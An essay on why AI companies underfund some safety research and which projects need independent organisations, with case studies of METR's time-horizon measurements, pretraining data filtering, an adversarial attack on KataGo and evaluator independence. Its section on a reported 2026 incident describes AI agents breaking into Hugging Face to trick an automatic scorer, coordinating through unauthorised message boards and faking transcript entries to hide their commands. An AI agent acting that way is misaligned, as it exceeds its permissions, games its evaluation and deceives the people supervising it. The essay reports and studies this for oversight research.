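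Scores on benchmarks of how well a model satisfies human preferences were mostly correlated with capability. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, which uses language models to grade conversations, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models. It was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 78% and 89% for two datasets that researchers use to study the supervision of very advanced AI. Around half of the safety benchmarks were correlated with capability in this way. A company that makes its models more capable will usually improve these scores without trying to make the models safer, so donors have little reason to pay for the improvement.

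More capable models, however, tended to be less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. On three sets of jailbreak attacks, the correlation between capability and resistance ranged from −28% to −43%. More capable models were also more inclined to repeat back whatever the user believed (−67%), and they knew more that could help someone build a biological weapon (−88%). On both measures, a higher score means a safer model. Progress on these problems would have to come from research aimed at them.

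A correlation across finished models cannot separate the effect of capability from that of safety training. Every developer had already given its chat models whatever safety training it chose, and the developers of the most capable models may have chosen differently. The models were also all from 2024 or earlier, so newer safeguards could have changed the pattern for jailbreaks. A high correlation may mean only that a benchmark is poor. Ren and colleagues found that one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure of the same thing had 20.1%. A company that chose the first measure would appear to improve this match whenever it made a model more accurate, without separate work on it.

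Companies have commercial reasons to defend their models against jailbreaks, even if greater capability alone does not make the models resistant. Failures can damage a company's reputation. Delaney and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose alter ego "Sydney" threatened users soon after launch. Reliable systems can also be used in surgical robots, driverless cars and other products where mistakes are expensive. A company therefore keeps a fairly large share of the benefit from protecting its own model. It has less reason to protect other companies' models, and publishing a defence may help attackers get round it. If attackers can switch to a competitor's less protected model, the public gains little from the first company's defence. Defences that any developer could use may therefore be a good example of unprofitable research, although jailbreak defences as a whole are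 a poor one.

Theory about systems that do not yet exist is much easier to classify as work that companies have little reason to fund. Some researchers want to build AI with a mathematical proof that its risk is below a certain level, and others try to define ideas such as agency precisely. This work gets little public attention, regulators cannot reasonably demand a scientific breakthrough, and it doesn't improve current products. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on designing AI to be safe from the start, the category that includes this theory.

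Some of this research has found other funders. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, put £59 million into a programme on proofs of safety. The companies might also be right to stay away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent organisation with no product to sell, had long promoted research on the foundations of agency, but moved away from it because it no longer expected significant results in time.

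### What companies publish

Delaney and colleagues counted the safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the research area that fitted it best.

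| Research area | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Make better use of people's judgements in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a system's pursuit of power or resources | 3 |
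| Honest AI | Make a model's statements match what it has learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Develop new kinds of AI that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Create models with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage that a misaligned model can do | 0 |

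Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered how research in each area could help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. They identified model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as areas that had few or no papers and where they did not expect the incentives to become much stronger. Model organisms, named after the animals that biologists study in place of humans, are especially awkward for a company because news that it had deliberately trained a deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage new regulation.

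The counts for the smaller areas are uncertain. An earlier version of the study missed some relevant papers because of errors in its code. Even in the corrected version, the count of zero for multi-agent safety understates what companies do. DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, which did not meet the search criteria. The study also covered papers only up to July 2024, and companies may have moved into some of these areas since then.

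The 19 papers on interpretability fit the theory less well than the 31 on human feedback. Most customers never see interpretability research, and its commercial benefits are indirect. It may impress potential recruits, help developers improve their models or prepare a company for rules that require it to explain its systems' decisions. But Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the papers may reflect that company's history and values. If so, a company's leaders can choose to fund research that a simple calculation of profit would not justify.

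Strauss and colleagues used a larger sample and a wider definition of safety. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. When a paper had authors at several institutions, each institution got credit in proportion to its number of authors.

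By this count, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', so companies do pay for a good deal of safety research. But they concentrate on aligning and testing models before release, and much less of their work is about what happens once people are using the products. Strauss and colleagues found terms connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other high-risk subjects in the titles or abstracts of 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

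The difference between 4% and 6% is small, and universities don't have products to protect, so something besides profit must be keeping researchers away from these subjects. For academics, one likely reason is that they can't get the data. Strauss and colleagues also blame concern about existential risk, which they think has drawn both companies and universities towards the dangers of the models themselves. Many people in AI safety would say those are the greatest dangers.

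The results for particular subjects fit the economics better. After the adjustment for authorship, companies had 24 papers on hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies, and universities had 28. Since universities published more than twice as many papers overall, inaccuracy made up about twice as large a share of the companies' output. Companies had 8 papers on misinformation and universities had 53, so the companies' share was about a third of the universities'. Customers notice a chatbot's mistakes and may stop paying for it, whereas misinformation mostly hurts people who aren't the company's customers. The numbers are small and come from a keyword search, so they are only suggestive.

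### The superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised the kind of resources that expensive safety research needs. It announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had helped develop training from human feedback. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

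*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the work of the team promised this computing power, who said it never received anything close to that share. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. When it asked for extra GPUs between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had prevented its more ambitious projects.

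Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its remaining members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would merge the team into its wider research. That August, Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers had left in the following months, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

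The evidence that Leike's team was short of compute is fairly strong. Kahn's sources were anonymous, mostly for fear of losing their jobs or shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

It is harder to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short because the promise was vague. One source said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. The words "to date" also limited the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total had doubled every year after that, 20% of the original amount would have been only 2.5% of the total three years later, so OpenAI could have kept the promise while using a small part of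 its compute for the work.

The pledge fits the theory that companies underfund research that brings them little of the benefit. Any GPU the team used was unavailable for products and other research, and controlling a hypothetical superintelligence would not bring in revenue for years. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president, responded to Leike by emphasising rigorous testing of models under development and the "harmony of safety and capabilities". Such work is much closer to the company's products.

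But office politics may explain part of the shortage. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated, which left the team without a leader who could win arguments about its budget. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse at that point, though another said they had existed from the start. This was also one team at one company, and OpenAI has since supported outside alignment research through the Alignment Project.

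### Why companies sometimes pay

The simple example leaves out several reasons for companies to pay for safety research. A good reputation for safety helps them attract staff and customers. Delaney and colleagues cite surveys in which most respondents were concerned about the risks of AI and supported efforts to reduce them. A serious accident would probably strengthen this incentive, since customers and investors would ask questions they had not thought of before.

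However, a company may be able to gain a reputation for safety without doing the research, and real safety work improves its reputation only to the extent that outsiders can recognise it. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a general improvement in capability as progress in safety. They say that Google DeepMind, for example, used a test called BBQ Disambiguated as a safety measure, even though the test's creators had included it only for comparison and scores on it had a 77% correlation with general capability.

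Regulation has a more direct effect. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose AI, and a company that can't sell its product without passing an evaluation has a clear reason to pay for the research behind that evaluation. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, so a company may need ways to remove a person's data from a model without retraining it from scratch. A law requiring outside audits would have a similar effect, at least on the subjects the auditors examined. Companies may also want to develop the tests themselves to influence what regulators require, and Delaney and colleagues worry that they might make the tests too easy.

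The values of a company's leaders also matter. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all had founders who were concerned about large-scale risks from AI. Delaney and colleagues left these values out of their analysis because it was unclear how they would affect the choice of research, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise. Still, companies sometimes give away safety research that their competitors can use. For example, Anthropic researchers released the code and benchmarks from a project in which AI agents corrected faults in small models.

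None of this contradicts Arrow, who predicted only that firms would spend too little on research. A company can employ a large safety team and still turn down the $10 million project because it would keep only 5% of the benefit. The premise holds as long as some valuable projects are like this, even if companies spend much more on the rest. Arrow proposed that governments and other funders that do not have to make a profit should pay for more research. He thought that research institutes funded by industry, government and philanthropy could play a larger part.

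Such an institute can't always replace a company, because the company owns the models. For example, Adly Templeton and others found features inside a language model that corresponded to concepts such as deception and power-seeking, and could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature. An outside group would need the developer's permission to try this on a closed model.

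## Which projects meet both conditions

The first two premises could both be true even if no project met both conditions. The table sorts some real safety work by size and by whether a company would earn enough from it to fund it. The argument for independent organisations holds only if some projects fall in the bottom right cell.

| | Profitable for a company | Unprofitable for a company |
|---|---|---|
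| **Small enough for a university group** | Correcting a known fault in a small chatbot | Re-analysing published test results; most theory |
| **Too large for a university group** | Training large models with human feedback; protecting a company's own model against jailbreaks | Possibly: timing professionals on long tasks; training models from scratch to test a safety measure; attacking superhuman systems; opening very large models to outside study |

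Universities and companies can both do small profitable projects, and small unprofitable ones suit universities. For example, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, recalculated some of METR's best-known results. The work needed statistical skill much more than staff or GPUs.

The boundaries between the cells are blurred. Training with human feedback moved from the right-hand column to the left within a few years. A project that is too large for a group with four GPUs may be manageable for one with 64. The candidates for the bottom right cell therefore need a closer look, including theory, which some people would put there.

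### Timing people on long tasks

METR measures what AI systems can do by how long people take over the same work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They fitted each model's results to the formula

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

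where p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%, so a model has an even chance at a task exactly as long as its horizon.

The formula is easy to use, but t is expensive to measure. METR assembled 170 tasks. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience did most of the longer tasks. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. The roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours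 in total, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at longer tasks succeeded.

The best model in the study, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

The timing alone amounts to about 15 months of full-time work for one person. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its study of AI agents, that would cost about $380,000, though METR may have paid a different rate. Somebody also had to write the tasks, check the recordings and run the models. The paper has 26 authors, who all did the work at METR.

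Timing people takes more work as AI improves, because only long tasks can show how capable the best models are. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. But only five of these long tasks had measured human times, down from six, and METR estimated the rest. Getting three successful times for each of the other 26 might take six attempts per task, because people often fail more than half of their attempts at long tasks. At eight hours per attempt, that comes to about 1,250 hours, half as much as all the timing in the original study. Soon afterwards, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), even the enlarged set had few tasks left that the best models could not do.

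A professor could ask students to do the tasks for much less than $150 an hour, but the results would mean something different, because a time horizon depends on who is timed. When METR gave contractors some real problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A maintainer fixed one of the problems in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Students' times would presumably differ from both groups'.

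Companies have some reason to pay for such measurements, since many have promised to choose their safeguards based on what their models can do. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems with people's estimates of how long each would take. But these people did not time themselves doing the work, and Kwa and colleagues found that METR's contractors took longer on the easiest problems than estimated. A company also gains little from measuring its competitors' models, although METR needed models from many companies to find the trend. Timing therefore meets both conditions fairly well.

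Other researchers can use the times without repeating the work. Most of METR's longer tasks come from HCAST, a collection of 189 tasks in 78 families. METR has published 11 of the families, and *Think Fast* (2026) used them to study the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

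It is less certain how well the results apply to real work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that most jobs involve other people and have goals that a computer can't score, and that AI agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole. METR also reports horizons at a 50% success rate, but someone relying on a model might care more about 99%. Measuring the 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks.

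### Training models to test a safety measure

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a real project much like the imaginary ten-model study used earlier to illustrate training costs. The researchers wanted to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can train such a model further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added to a finished model. The researchers thought dangerous knowledge would be harder to train into a model that had never learned it, so they removed text about dangerous biology from the training data.

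Their filter searched for 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on risky biology. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A gentler version sent such documents to a small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) and removed only those that scored above a threshold. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and others with unfiltered data.

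The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model got 43% right and the two main filtered models got about 35% and 34%, while guessing would get 25%. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The filtering still limited what the models learned after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after a model is trained could withstand.

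The filter has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, for example with a search tool. Filtering also seems to work for specific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, so the results may not apply to much more capable ones.

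Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed to train a model. Most of the expense came from comparing versions of the training data, because each version needed its own model. One full training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, which was five days on the team's 128 H100s but would be 163 days on four. The team's released models came from four long runs on different data, which would take about 19 months on four H100s. The team did all this training under a contract for $476,000 of computing. The biology questions and documents came from an earlier project, which had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

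One of the Alignment Project's largest grants would easily cover the computing contract. A university group with such a grant would still need someone who could run 128 GPUs. In this project, that was Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that had already trained open models of the same design. Stephen Casper, of the UK's AI Security Institute, led the attempts to break the safeguards. Seven of the ten authors belonged to the institute, including two who were also at the University of Oxford. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, donated GPUs for developing the filter. The attacks ran on Isambard, a computing cluster that an alliance of British universities helps maintain.

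Companies might have paid for some of this. A developer with a closed model could use a filter as an extra defence against jailbreaks, and adding one to a training run it had already planned would cost very little. But it would have less reason to train several weak models just to compare filters and then publish the results for its competitors. The developer of an open-weight model would also keep little of the benefit, since most of the people the filter might protect are not its customers. The project meets the profit condition quite well, and it meets the size condition for most university groups but not for the best-equipped.

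The team gave away 18 models, including two from a failed experiment. For those two, the researchers had added invented biology documents full of errors to the training data, hoping to make it harder for anyone to teach the models the real facts later. This worked no better than filtering alone. Other researchers can use the 18 models to study what a lack of knowledge looks like inside a model, without paying for the training again.

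### Attacking a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported their discovery that superhuman Go programs have catastrophic weaknesses. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program, the adversary, through many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to beat KataGo but did not become good at Go, so human amateurs could beat it.

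The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took only 20 GPU-days on V100s, an older data-centre chip. The trick failed once KataGo looked more than a few moves ahead. The researchers blocked it and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This second adversary won 97% of its games even when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before every move, the adversary still won 72%.

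One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an opponent was attempting the trick. The original adversary gradually stopped winning and lost all 50 of its games against one version from May 2023. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same version using much more search. Wang and colleagues thought that far more training against the trick might eventually make KataGo take too much compute to exploit.

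The ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The other two rounds of training brought the total to nearly 3,400 GPU-days, or more than two years on four V100s. A university with a large cluster could have done this training, and academics did much of the work. Tony Wang, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), invented the main algorithm and ran many of the experiments. Adam Gleave, who was at both Berkeley and FAR.AI, managed the project. Others at FAR.AI programmed the defence against early passing, tested the attack on other Go programs, provided the Go expertise and built a website for the games. Their support was close to the "technical team as a service" that FAR.AI's founders had offered to academics.

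Nobody was likely to make money by beating a free Go program. But at about the same time, Finbarr Timbers and others developed a similar attack on a proprietary copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The attack won 90% of its games when AlphaZero did no searching and 65% when it did a modest amount. So somebody with access to a private system was willing to support this kind of research. Companies have an even stronger reason to fund research into attacks on their own products, such as jailbreaks.

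The Go project is a weaker example of the gap than METR's timing or the filtered models. Its importance is also harder to judge because Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Still, many people had studied KataGo for years without finding the ring trick, which suggests that ordinary use is a poor way to find this kind of weakness.

### Access to very large models

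A researcher normally has to load a whole model into GPU memory to study what happens inside it. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and needs about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model takes at least eleven. A group with four GPUs can download the model but can't run it in this form.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, checked which models were studied in 184 interpretability papers. About 61% of the papers since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that researchers used weak models partly because large ones are expensive and difficult to run, though some may have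 chosen small models because they are easier to understand.

Many researchers can share one copy of a large model through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps the model loaded on its own GPUs. A researcher uses a free program called NNsight to specify which parts of the model to examine or change. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF, which carries them out as the model runs and returns only the results the researcher asked for. In one example, the researcher gives a smaller Llama model the words "The truth is the" and activates three particular neurons, which causes the model to continue with "lie" instead of "truth". This takes a few lines of code, and the researcher can do the same with a much larger model without dividing it among GPUs.

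The service seems both large and unprofitable. It needs many GPUs, and it needs engineers who can run a huge model across several machines while keeping different people's experiments separate. AI companies sell access to their models' answers but keep the internals of their best models secret. A cloud-computing company could offer the service for open-weight models, but most of its customers would be academics, who rarely have a budget for it.

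Yet nearly all of the 20 authors were at Northeastern University in Boston, so NDIF is a direct counterexample to the idea that universities cannot lead large, unprofitable projects. Northeastern did have help from Meta, which had paid to train Llama 3.1 405B and then given it away. But any other institution could have started from the same free model, so Meta's help doesn't explain why Northeastern built the service.

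### Theory about systems that don't exist yet

Research on the foundations of agency, or on mathematical proofs that an AI system is safe, costs much less. A theorist needs a salary, colleagues who can check the proofs and perhaps many years, but hardly any GPUs. Companies have little reason to fund it, so most of this work belongs in the small and unprofitable cell, with the doctoral student's theorem. The British government's programme on proofs of safety is large, but such a programme can divide its money among many small teams.

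Finding out whether a theory applies to a real system can be expensive. KataGo learned Go mainly by playing against itself. Researchers had already proved that idealised versions of this method lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Others had argued that in games like Go, the strongest players should rarely lose to generally weaker opponents. The ring adversary, which lost to amateurs, still exploited KataGo. Discovering how far KataGo was from the ideal took more than 2,000 GPU-days, although proving a theorem about idealised self-play takes no GPUs.

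Nobody can yet run the equivalent test on a system more capable than any that exists. Researchers can try a theory on today's models, which might be a large project, but good results would not prove that the theory holds for a much more capable system. Theory alone is therefore a poor reason to set up a large organisation. The case is better when the same people will also build the experiments, or when a team needs to work together for longer than a university grant would pay for.

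### Leading and contributing

University researchers helped attack KataGo, worked on the filtered models, built NDIF and re-analysed METR's results. A critic might conclude that universities can do this work and that independent organisations are unnecessary.

The early summary of FAR.AI's purpose referred only to projects too large for academia to lead, and contributing to a project is often much easier than leading it. Two statisticians could improve METR's estimates because METR had already spent thousands of hours collecting the times. A doctoral student could contribute an algorithm to the Go project without hiring the rest of the team. These contributions are compatible with the premise, and they make the independent organisations' work more valuable.

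NDIF can't be explained in this way, because a university led it. A team of 20 is too big to count as a university group, but excluding every university team that succeeds with a large project would mean that no evidence could count against the premise. It is more reasonable to accept that most university groups can't lead such projects but a few unusually large or well-supported ones can. A donor should then compare an independent organisation with the best university team available, not the average one.

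Most of the filtered models' authors worked for a government institute, which is not a university, a company or an independent nonprofit. Their project is therefore evidence that there is a gap, but weaker evidence that nonprofits in particular have to fill it.

These examples show that the bottom right cell isn't empty, but they can't show how many projects belong in it. Someone found the staff and the money for each of them. Projects that no institution could organise don't produce papers, so looking at papers can't reveal how many there are.

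How long a project must run may matter more than its size in determining whether a university can do it. The team behind the filtered models could stop after publishing its results, and others could still download the models years later. A university could do something similar with one good grant and borrowed engineers. NDIF has to keep its GPUs running for as long as researchers depend on it, so it will test whether a university can sustain a large service after starting it.

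METR's work timing people on tasks is the hardest of these projects to sustain, because the tasks lose their value as AI improves. In January 2026, METR estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that continued for three years, about as long as many research grants last, METR would have to replace a set of eight-hour tasks with tasks of about 2,600 hours. A single attempt would then take a person nearly 16 months of full-time work. Neither a university group nor METR, even with its permanent staff, could pay for that.

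An organisation in this position must be able to change its method when the old one stops working. METR has already replaced its own testing software with Inspect, a free program from the AI Security Institute, and is studying how success on its tests translates into real-world effects. A professor whose grant pays for a project described in advance may have to finish timing the eight-hour tasks even if the best models can already do them all.

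## Work whose value depends on who does it

Research that checks a developer's claims is worth more to the public when someone else does it, even if the project is small and the developer would willingly pay to do it itself. If a developer announces that its new model is safe, readers know the company wanted that result, so they may be unsure whether to believe it even if the company did the research well and published it.

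Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious fault. The company has a test that finds such a fault 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If readers trust the company to publish whatever it finds, a clean report lowers their estimate to about 2%. If they think it would leave out a bad result half the time, a clean report lowers the estimate only to 12%. An outside team with less access might find the fault only 60% of the time, but if readers are sure that it would publish, its clean report lowers the estimate to 9%. The outsiders have a worse test, yet readers learn more from their report. What counts is

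d × r,

where d is the chance that the tester finds a fault that exists, and r is the chance that the tester then publishes it. This comes to 0.45 for the company and 0.6 for the outsiders.

A company can also mislead readers by disclosing only part of a result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic published in August 2026 on the risks of its models. The company publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. In a private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but someone who read only that statement would probably not have guessed 1.97.

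### Four kinds of independence

An independent research organisation can still depend on an AI developer in several ways. Whether readers should believe its findings depends on at least four things:

- who pays it, and whether the payer could stop if it disliked the findings;
- whether it can see the models, records and people it needs without the developer's agreement;
- whether it can publish without the developer's approval;
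- whether its staff own shares in the developer, used to work there or hope to.

An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on another. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But it accepts free use of models from the companies it evaluates, and it can't examine a closed model unless the company lets it. The statisticians at Berkeley who re-analysed METR's results didn't need any developer's permission, but they could only use data METR had already collected.

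Accenture, a large consulting firm, is a harder case. Anthropic named it as its first outside evaluator with access comparable to an employee's, and pays it directly for the work. The two companies also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) exclude evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on any one client, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while having other significant business with it.

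### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what had happened. Their findings appeared in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist.

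They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its own investigation and repairs were adequate. It also ended the review period on 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

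The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and wrote) that OpenAI had selected. By the end they had about 1,300, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either.

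An outsider who receives a company's records needs a way to check whether they are complete. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. They also revised their report substantially after each return visit, so the public would have had a much poorer account if they had left after two days and not returned.

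OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators could mark important redactions and say whether there were any they could not describe. They reported that they had marked every redaction important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the unreleased model. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, the investigators made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone.

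Their findings changed the public explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about the automatic scorer so they could trick it into passing them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

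The investigators also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had faked, so that an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. This matters to anyone who relies on such records to supervise AI. The fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI might have published all this anyway, since its own investigation was still under way. But its report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning, while the outside report quotes a great deal.

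The investigators could not read most of the material themselves. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. These assistants made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. Wijk and colleagues warned that the summaries might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. That warning applies especially to the most vivid parts of the story, such as the claims in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that the agents "built an organization" and "sacrificed their own".

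### What outsiders give up for access

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a plane crash whether or not the airline agrees. METR and Redwood have no such power over AI companies, so they have to negotiate for access.

A bad access deal can leave the public no better informed than if outside researchers had worked without access. Suppose an outside team can find 60% of serious faults and publish all of them. A developer offers access that would let the team find 80%, in exchange for the right to block a quarter of the team's findings. The public would still learn about only 60% of the faults (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). If the developer could block only one finding in ten, the public would learn about 72%, and the team should probably accept.

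Companies have sought a good deal of control over outside reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR examine their most capable internal models but approved which non-public information it could disclose. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The companies worried about their trade secrets. The problem is difficult even if everyone is honest, because the details of how a company trains a model can be both commercially valuable and important for judging the model's risks.

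An evaluator that studies a company from the inside may be unable to publish its best evidence, as happened when METR studied the speed of research at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

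Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them as a way to protect commercial information and avoid showing other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious argument, because helping everyone go faster would worsen the risks METR worries about. But outsiders cannot judge whether it justifies each redaction, because they cannot see what Anthropic removed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. They have to rely on METR's judgement about the evidence it could not discuss, so its independence matters most there.

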